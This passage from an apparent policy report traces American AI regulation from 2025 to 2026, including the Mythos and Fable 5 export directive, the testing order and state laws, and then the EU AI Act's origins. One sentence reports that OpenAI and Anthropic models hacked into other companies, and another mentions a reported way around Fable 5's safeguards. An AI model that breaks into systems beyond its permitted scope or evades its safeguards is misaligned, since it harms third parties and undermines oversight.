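| Other countries | The same rules for buyers and sellers everywhere | Cooperation on safety, even with competitors | Allies should use American technology, and China should have less influence |

Trump's advisers gave the government more to do than the Clinton administration's drafters had in 1997, because they considered AI a national asset. The 1997 drafters had considered government mostly a nuisance to a market that would benefit every country. Trump's advisers wanted the government to speed up permits for data centers, tighten controls on chip exports and study Chinese models for censorship. They also wanted federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological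 bias". The Clinton administration had encouraged filters and ratings but had not proposed to judge the political slant of what it bought.

Trump left AI largely unrestricted at home, as the security explanation predicts for a technology that officials see as an asset. The explanation also predicts restrictions at the border, which fits the Action Plan better than what he did afterward. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful AI chips to approved customers in China if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue.

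### The 1990s internet as a model

Cruz, who became chairman of the Commerce Committee in 2025, did the most to present the Clinton policy as a precedent. In 2024, he and former senator Phil Gramm opened an article against Biden's order by praising Clinton's light touch, according to Lawfare. At the May 2025 hearing where Altman testified, Cruz said Congress should learn from "the dawn of the internet". Altman set aside his prepared opening and described himself as "a child of the internet revolution".

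Supporters of a light touch argue first that it promotes economic growth. Cruz argued that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, thanks to technology and shale oil and gas. He said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* that Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" had killed its technology industry. He added that AI would become a tool of surveillance and control if China won the AI race. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) endorsed the comparison with the internet, and the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) used Magaziner's speeches to argue for applying the same principles to AI. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said, "We've got to let the private sector cook" (R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to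 Beat China*).

Cruz also thought the country already had enough law. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let a company ask for a federal rule to be waived or changed for two years if it agreed to limit the risks to health and consumers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he stressed that conduct "illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI", and that judges were already applying ordinary law on negligence, contracts and copyright. The Clinton administration had also favored light regulation, but it had argued the opposite, that old laws might not suit the internet.

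His history is unreliable in places. Europe did not have the system of prior approval he described, because its E-Commerce Directive ruled out general licenses for online services. He also told the hearing that the 1998 moratorium on internet taxes was for ten years, but Congress first set it at three.

Vance made a different argument, that strict rules "unfairly benefit incumbents". This is Stigler's theory, and it would have been a fair suspicion in 2023, when the market leader asked for licensing. But by September 2025 Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had embraced the hands-off approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). The largest sellers of AI evidently expected to do better without rules.

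Opponents cite the internet as a reason not to delay regulating AI. Coons and Graham made this argument in 2023, and the harm to social media users strengthens it. One group of critics told Good Morning America that the Action Plan "prioritizes corporate profits over public safety" and would let companies release untested products. A more moderate objection, published in Lawfare, is that some rules help a country compete. Safety requirements might lead companies to make better products and increase public trust in those products. Trump's own advisers gave this view some support in the Action Plan, writing that industries such as health care were slow to adopt AI partly because people distrusted it and there were no clear standards for managing its risks.

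The light-touch argument is strongest for ordinary uses of AI, where existing law applies and courts can compensate people who are hurt. It is weaker for the dangers that Biden's order addressed, because no lawsuit could make up for an epidemic. The internet posed no comparable risk in 1997, so its success is little evidence of how to handle one.

### California and New York

Since Congress did not act, advocates of control went to the states, as Baumgartner and Jones's theory predicts. In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener sponsored a bill, SB 1047, that covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. Developers would have needed a safety plan, yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led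 to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size, when a small model used in a hospital or a power grid could do more harm than a large one used for customer service. That criticism is reasonable, but it would also justify a broader bill. Newsom did not propose one and instead asked a group of experts for advice.

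In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which drew on the experts' report and left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the new liability. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

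| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, with agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Follow a safety plan and submit to audits | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by the state, including for severe harm | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
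| In force from | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both laws make large developers explain how they manage severe risks, but neither requires them to get permission before release. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Much of this is similar to what companies promised the White House in 2023, but they can now be fined if they don't follow through.

### The attempt to stop state laws

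The companies and their allies in Washington wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws regulating AI. In the Senate, Cruz changed the ban into a condition on federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill.

Republicans were divided. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Cruz and then abandoned it. State attorneys general and Republican governors also objected. On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost, so the opposition was smaller than the vote suggests.

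Mayors fought the 1998 internet tax moratorium even though it was much shorter and narrower than the proposed ban on state AI rules. The ban would have suspended state rules on many subjects, and Congress offered no federal rules to replace them, which helps to explain its defeat.

Trump's advisers then used the Action Plan to tell agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money and to limit funds if those rules might make the spending less effective. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* described the instruction as a response to the loss in Congress. That autumn, Republican leaders failed to attach a ban on state AI rules to the annual defense bill.

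On December 11, 2025, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order directed at state AI laws. The White House (2025) argued that fifty sets of rules would be hard for start-ups to follow, that some states were forcing "ideological bias" into models, and that some were regulating business beyond their borders. Its example of bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, the problem that had most concerned the White House in 2022.

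The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws that conflicted with federal policy. It also asked Trump's advisers to draft a bill overriding those laws. In March 2026 they sent Congress recommendations that would have left states free to protect children but not to regulate AI development. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so companies still had to obey those laws until a court or Congress intervened, as the law firm Lathrop GPM advised its clients.

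### What the lobbying bought

The number of organizations that reported lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. The count includes universities, hospitals and unions as well as technology companies, so it measures interest in the subject more than support for one side. OpenAI's lobbying spending grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic, which wanted more regulation than OpenAI, also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year on lobbying on all subjects.

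Campaign money soon exceeded these sums. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favor a single, light national standard. The fund said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, organized a rival network for candidates who wanted stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to part of it in February 2026. Meta planned to spend $65 million, mainly on state elections.

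By March 2026, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Trump had canceled Biden's reporting requirement, as companies that wanted little regulation had hoped. Congress had twice failed to pass a federal law blocking state AI rules, which the companies also wanted. The companies' opponents had won disclosure laws in California and New York, but no state required an audit or approval before a company released a model.

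The dates limit how much this money can explain. Leading the Future did not exist when Trump revoked Biden's order or when the Senate voted on the ban. Republicans had promised the repeal in 2024, when large AI companies were still telling Congress that they supported some federal rules. The evidence for industry influence is better in the states. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after most of California's largest AI companies had campaigned against it. After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Hochul's changes removed a rule against releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. That rule was the only part of the bill that could have kept a product off the market.

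## American AI policy, April to December 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model that it would not sell to the public because the model was too good at finding ways to break into computers. Ten weeks later, the Commerce Department forced the company to take two newer models offline, although President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier. Officials still described AI as a race that the United States could lose through regulation, and most of what they asked of developers that year was voluntary.

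| 2026 | What happened | Force |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic shares its Mythos model with selected companies only | The company's own choice |
| Late April | The White House opposes wider access to Mythos | Informal objection |
| June 2 | Trump signs an order on testing models before release | Voluntary for developers |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Compulsory |
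| Late June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to approved partners | At the government's request |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the license requirement | Conditions, with a threat to reimpose it |
| August | Officials finish a testing framework and keep it private | Voluntary |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a safety accord | Voluntary |

### Mythos and the limit on its users

Attackers break into computers by exploiting mistakes in software, called vulnerabilities. The most useful are zero-days, which the software's makers do not yet know about. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every leading browser and operating system. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes one flaw that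 had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a video program that five million automated tests had missed. By June the model had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity (InfoQ, 2026).

Anthropic briefed the government and gave the model to a group of companies so they could fix their software first, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. The company warned that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

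In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organizations to the project, for a total of roughly 120. White House officials objected, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The two sides had just begun to resolve a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its software without conditions, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). In February, the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

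In *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Kahn (2026) calls the White House's control over Mythos a kind of "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but OpenAI offered it to more partners with less scrutiny from American officials. The danger of the technology therefore explains why officials wanted some limit, but not why they imposed it on one company.

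### The testing order

By May several departments were competing to test new AI models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested them under agreements with the leading developers, but its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information. Intelligence agencies wanted the work, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested reviewing AI models much as the FDA reviews drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

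The order these officials drafted was much milder than drug approval. Developers could choose to give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

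David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had phoned the president that morning. Kahn reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, made similar calls. Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. But on the call he told Trump that a voluntary review would work as a license in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

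The evidence of lobbying is unusually clear here, because officials had spent weeks negotiating the text and Trump reversed the plan within hours of calls from people with a stake in it. He may not have needed much persuading, however. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that one source said he "just hates regulation". The industry was also divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the strongest hacking models, had indicated that they favored the review.

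The law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was worth signing but conceded that it had drawbacks. A developer that took part would release its models later than a rival that did not. Government testers might struggle to keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Officials who helped choose a model's early users could also favor some firms over others. But they argued that without an agreed procedure, officials would still intervene privately, on terms invented for each case, and that a White House facing an emergency would overreach. They published this on May 26, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came 17 days later.

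Trump signed the order on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found its text nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published in May. The important difference was that the longest review period fell from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with the shorter period, and reports that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. The May draft already contained that clause, so the calls to Trump did not produce it, though Sacks may have asked for it earlier. The calls delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the review period.

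The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the director of the National Security Agency the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, for agencies and companies to coordinate repairs to software flaws.

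President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report their test results, but it selected models by the amount of computing used to train them. Trump's order selected models by what they can do, which is a better criterion, but dropped the reporting requirement. It also left out biological weapons and loss of human control, two dangers that had worried Biden's advisers.

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. The firm also warned that voluntary schemes tend to become expected once most of an industry joins. Sacks had raised much the same objection, and the shorter review period did not address it.

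### The export directive of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its new model for general use. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

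Amazon's security team had reportedly told the White House about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen the method expose only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but officials gave no details of their concern in the letter, so outsiders could not judge how serious it was.

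The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. The department has regularly used such notices to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

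Neither ground fits well. The regulation concerns named countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality, which Mayer Brown says is unprecedented. The department had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The larger difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

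Officials could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own system on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* weakens the argument by noting that although engineers can also, with difficulty, work backward from a finished program to its source code, the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from the rule on deemed exports.

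The administration had weakened its own legal position. A Biden rule of January 2025 would have put model weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department dropped it that May, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". When officials wanted to restrict a model quickly a year later, they had no category made for that purpose.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Three days later Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organizations. According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), talks had "yielded significant progress". On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic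 had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if the company fell short.

The directive lasted 18 days and ended before a court could decide whether the department had the power to issue it. It left Anthropic bound by commitments that no other developer is known to have made under threat of a license requirement.

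### Was it still a hands-off policy?

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the directive a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier opposition to export limits on American models. Legally, however, the two are compatible. The clause against licensing in the June 2 order begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the testing program and leaves the Commerce Department's powers under other laws intact. A developer could therefore rely on Trump's promise that it would not need permission to release a model, and still lose the model ten days later under export law.

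Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker, and its dispute with the military was recent. But OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners in late June at the government's request, before releasing it more widely on July 9. Sacks also said publicly that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as possible. However, the government only made a request of OpenAI, before its release, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after the company had released its model. Security concerns probably explain why officials acted at all, and the bad relationship may explain why they were harsher with Anthropic.

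The directive fits the security explanation in one respect, because Lutnick divided users by nationality rather than behavior. Like the encryption export controls of the 1990s, it was aimed at foreigners but also took a product away from Americans. European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

### The unpublished framework

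Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing program. On August 3 they announced they had finished, and the next day they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. They did not publish the program document. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested edits in late July, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026).

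Keeping the tests secret is defensible, because publishing a list of hacking tasks would help developers prepare for them and might help attackers. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rest of the framework, such as who may take part, how long a review lasts and what happens when a model does badly. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy too. The arrangement resembles Stigler's picture of regulation, in which established firms help write rules that newcomers cannot read.

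Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, wrote to the administration before the meeting. They asked what standard made a model a security risk, which law authorized the export directive, which agencies made the decision and how a company could appeal. They warned that customers who feared sudden shutdowns would move to Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Gioino that customers choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that unpredictable policy made matters worse. His explanation is more plausible, since the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and the price difference is ongoing.

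In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. These were focusing events in Birkland's sense, and they came from the technology itself. The main federal response to them was another set of promises. The year's one compulsory measure had come in June, when Anthropic knew of no harm from the flaw in question. This sequence does not fit the idea that visible harm sets a government's stance, which would predict the strictest measures after the incidents.

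### The accord and the new name

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed those promises on September 29. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), but on paper it goes further than the commitments Biden obtained in 2023, because it includes outside audits. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 also required audits, but California's legislators left them out of the one he signed in 2025. Unlike the accord, however, the California law allows the state to fine a company that ignores its own safety framework.

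The same day, Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The administration had made a similar change in 2025, when it removed "safety" from the name of the institute that tests models.

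The new name was an incomplete attempt at framing because it identifies no problem, cause or remedy. It makes the technology sound like an achievement, which suits a president who presents AI as a race to win. But AI researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, and many use it when warning that humans could lose control. The White House therefore applied to current products the term for what its critics fear most. CIA Director John Ratcliffe had already complicated the positive framing in June by comparing the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

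Early signs suggest that the name "Super Intelligence" did not catch on outside the government. On September 29 and 30, Axios wrote of an AI "constitution", and Infosecurity Magazine put "Super Intelligence" in quotation marks and called the signatories "AI Giants". Fox Business used "SI" for the accord but told readers that Trump was "rebranding AI". Two days of headlines are thin evidence, and official usage can spread slowly. But a frame succeeds when people with different interests adopt it, and even outlets that reported the order prominently still had to explain the new term using the old one.

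### How much each pressure mattered

The president, his party and his stated policy were the same in June as in March, but the models had become more capable. This is the best explanation for the timing of federal action. It also explains why officials concentrated on hacking, the ability that Mythos had demonstrated. It explains the form of the rules less well, because two companies had models of similar strength in the spring and the White House restricted only one of them.

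Lobbying had a large effect on the order and a small one on the directive. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg delayed a voluntary program and shortened its review period, but they did not prevent it. The companies with the most to lose from the June 12 letter learned of it too late to lobby, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating over safeguards. In July, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described Washington's approach as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which suggests that Microsoft could not get what it wanted just by calling the president.

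Security agencies gained new authority. The NSA now decides which commercial models deserve special attention, a task the Commerce Department had wanted to keep for its own testers. Some people in the negotiations wanted testing to be mandatory, but the agencies did not get a permanent power to hold back a release. Lutnick, a cabinet member with a business background, took the strongest measure, using a regulation about military intelligence. Describing AI as a security threat let him use that regulation, and that description mattered more here than the influence of any single agency.

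### Voters and Congress

Most Americans, including most Republicans, fear what AI will do to jobs, education and children's mental health, according to the polls Kahn reviews. On May 22, the day after Trump canceled the signing, the Future of Life Institute published a survey of Republican voters in which 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The second figure probably overstates the demand for regulation, because the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and few respondents would oppose blocking a threat to national security. The first is more informative, because those voters wanted more than Trump was willing to sign.

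That same week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other supporters of the president urged him to require tests and approval for powerful models. Trump listened to Sacks instead. Safety testing falls under what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, and the few firms that would pay for it could call the president directly. By September the administration was worried enough about public opinion to hold a summit on it, but voters got only the accord. Voters affected how Trump talked about AI more than what companies had to do.

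In November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. The election came after all of the year's main decisions, so it could have influenced them only through politicians' expectations.

The new Congress will inherit several proposals. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own plan the same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act, whose text changed in November, and the SAFE AI Act are also under discussion. Any such law has to settle whether outsiders will audit developers, whether an agency can order a company to fix or withdraw a model, and whether federal rules will displace state ones.

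The accord has narrowed the dispute over audits. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Trahan's complaint in June that "No independent auditors verify their safety claims". Six companies have since accepted the principle of independent audits, so the remaining question is whether the law should require them and punish firms that fail.

Corrective orders are more contentious, but the events of June strengthened the case for them. Trahan also objected that no agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong. Lutnick intervened anyway by private letter, on a doubtful legal basis and without a published standard. Anthropic protested the letter but supported a power to block unsafe releases if Congress wrote it into a "transparent, fair, clear" process. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise argues that democratic processes should settle such choices.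 Both companies may prefer a regulator with written rules to a president their rivals can lobby. The strongest objection to corrective orders, which Sacks also raised against voluntary testing, is that a power meant for emergencies can become a routine licensing requirement.

Overriding state laws may be the hardest part of a federal AI law to agree on. Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and in March 2026 his advisers asked Congress for a single national standard. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI rules in 2025, when Congress was offering nothing to replace them. A federal law with audits and corrective orders would provide a replacement, but legislators from California and New York would still have to accept that it was at least as good as their states' existing laws.

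Democrats cannot pass any of this alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto what reaches him. But the committees they will run can hold hearings without 60 votes or Trump's approval, and Gillibrand's questions about the June directive and the August framework are an obvious place to start.

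## AI rules in the European Union and China

The European Commission proposed a binding law on AI in April 2021, and the first Chinese rules on AI services took effect in March 2022. Both governments acted before the release of ChatGPT, which started the American debate. European officials mostly saw AI as a product that might injure people or violate their rights, while Chinese officials mostly saw it as a source of information that might unsettle the public. Both governments also wanted a strong AI industry and later loosened some of their rules.

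### From strategy to proposal in Europe

The EU's first AI strategy, published in April 2018, was mostly about catching up. The Commission estimated that private investors had put between €2.4 billion and €3.2 billion into AI in Europe in 2016, compared with at least €12.1 billion in North America. It wanted companies and governments to invest €20 billion by the end of 2020. The strategy promised little regulation beyond non-binding ethics guidelines, which a group of 52 experts wrote.

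In July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised the European Parliament that if it elected her president of the Commission, she would put forward AI legislation in her first 100 days. She won by nine votes. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a white paper, a consultation document that suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission noted that a German ethics commission had called for a five-level system of regulation and that Denmark and Malta were starting certification schemes. It warned that separate national rules would split the single market, as it had feared with genetically modified crops in the 1980s.

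No famous AI accident prompted these rules. The closest event was a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The European Commission had published its white paper on AI eleven months earlier, so the scandal may have strengthened the case for a law but did not start the process.

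### The product-safety template

The Commission built its proposal of April 21, 2021, on the system the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that system, legislators set general requirements and private standards bodies work out the technical details. Products that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the law. The manufacturer checks its own product or, for riskier products, pays an independent "notified body" to do so, then attaches the CE mark. National inspectors look for violations after the product goes on sale.

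The Commission added classes of risk to this template. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems included AI safety components in products that already needed an independent check, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, grading exams, judging credit and policing. Developers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Chatbot developers would have to make sure people were told they were talking to a machine. The Commission proposed no new duties for most other software.

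This was a controlling stance toward high-risk AI, since sellers would have to show compliance before release. For most of the listed uses, though, they would assess the evidence themselves. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which it withdrew in 2025. But a revised directive on defective products, which national governments must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product.

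Justo-Hanani (2022), in *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform*, tested three explanations for why Europe chose binding rules: global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure, and the preferences of actors inside Europe. She traced the sequence of decisions and checked how well each explanation fit. She concluded that all three drove the reform and that they account for its different stages, from defining the problem to making the decision.

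That is plausible, but a test that every candidate explanation passes cannot show which one matters most, and she was writing before the final bargaining over the law. Competition is the least informative of the three because governments can use it to justify opposite policies. In 2020 the Commission argued that clear rules would make people trust AI and so speed up its use. Five years later it argued that delaying the same rules would be good for competitiveness.

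### ChatGPT and the fight over foundation models

The 2021 proposal sorted systems by their intended purpose, but a large language model has no single purpose. National governments and OpenAI had both noticed this problem before ChatGPT appeared. *Time* magazine later revealed that in 2022 OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. On December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the governments agreed on a position that would extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems but leave the details for later.

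Members of the European Parliament went further in June 2023, when they sought to make the developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, reduce foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Negotiations with the governments seemed to be moving toward duties for the most powerful models until a meeting on November 9, when France, Germany and Italy opposed regulating foundation models at all. The Parliament's representatives left two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), which called the change of position a sudden U-turn made under pressure from national AI companies.

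Ten days later, Euractiv (2023) reported on a paper by Germany, France and Italy that proposed codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The three governments argued that the dangers came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Under their plan, the ChatGPT app could face strict rules, but the GPT-4 model underneath it would not (Fortune, 2023).

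Fortune attributed the French and German change of position to domestic interests. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, a model developer with money from SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Macron, led lobbying for the French developer Mistral. The evidence for industry influence is good because the governments changed their position late, together, and in the direction their own companies wanted. American developers would also have benefited, but the two governments were not trying to help them.

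The three governments' argument was reasonable for a model that sorts email but weak for one with a dangerous flaw, since a small company that builds a product on somebody else's model can rarely find or fix the flaw. Critics on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, objected that nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises. On November 28, a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter warning against leaving foundation models out.

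Negotiators reached a compromise on December 8, 2023, after three days of talks. It divided general-purpose models into two tiers:

- The developer of any such model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Free open-source models escape some of these duties.
- The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order of the same year.

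France, Germany and Italy did not get the self-regulation they had asked for, but the AI Act lets companies release a model without permission and use a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, before the law was final, which embarrassed officials who had defended the company as Europe's independent alternative to American firms.

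### The delay

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its requirements were due to take effect in stages over three years. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but on November 19 the Commission proposed a pause in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

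Its official reason was that the system needed to apply the rules did not exist. In May 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, shows that they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. National governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, according to Gao's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

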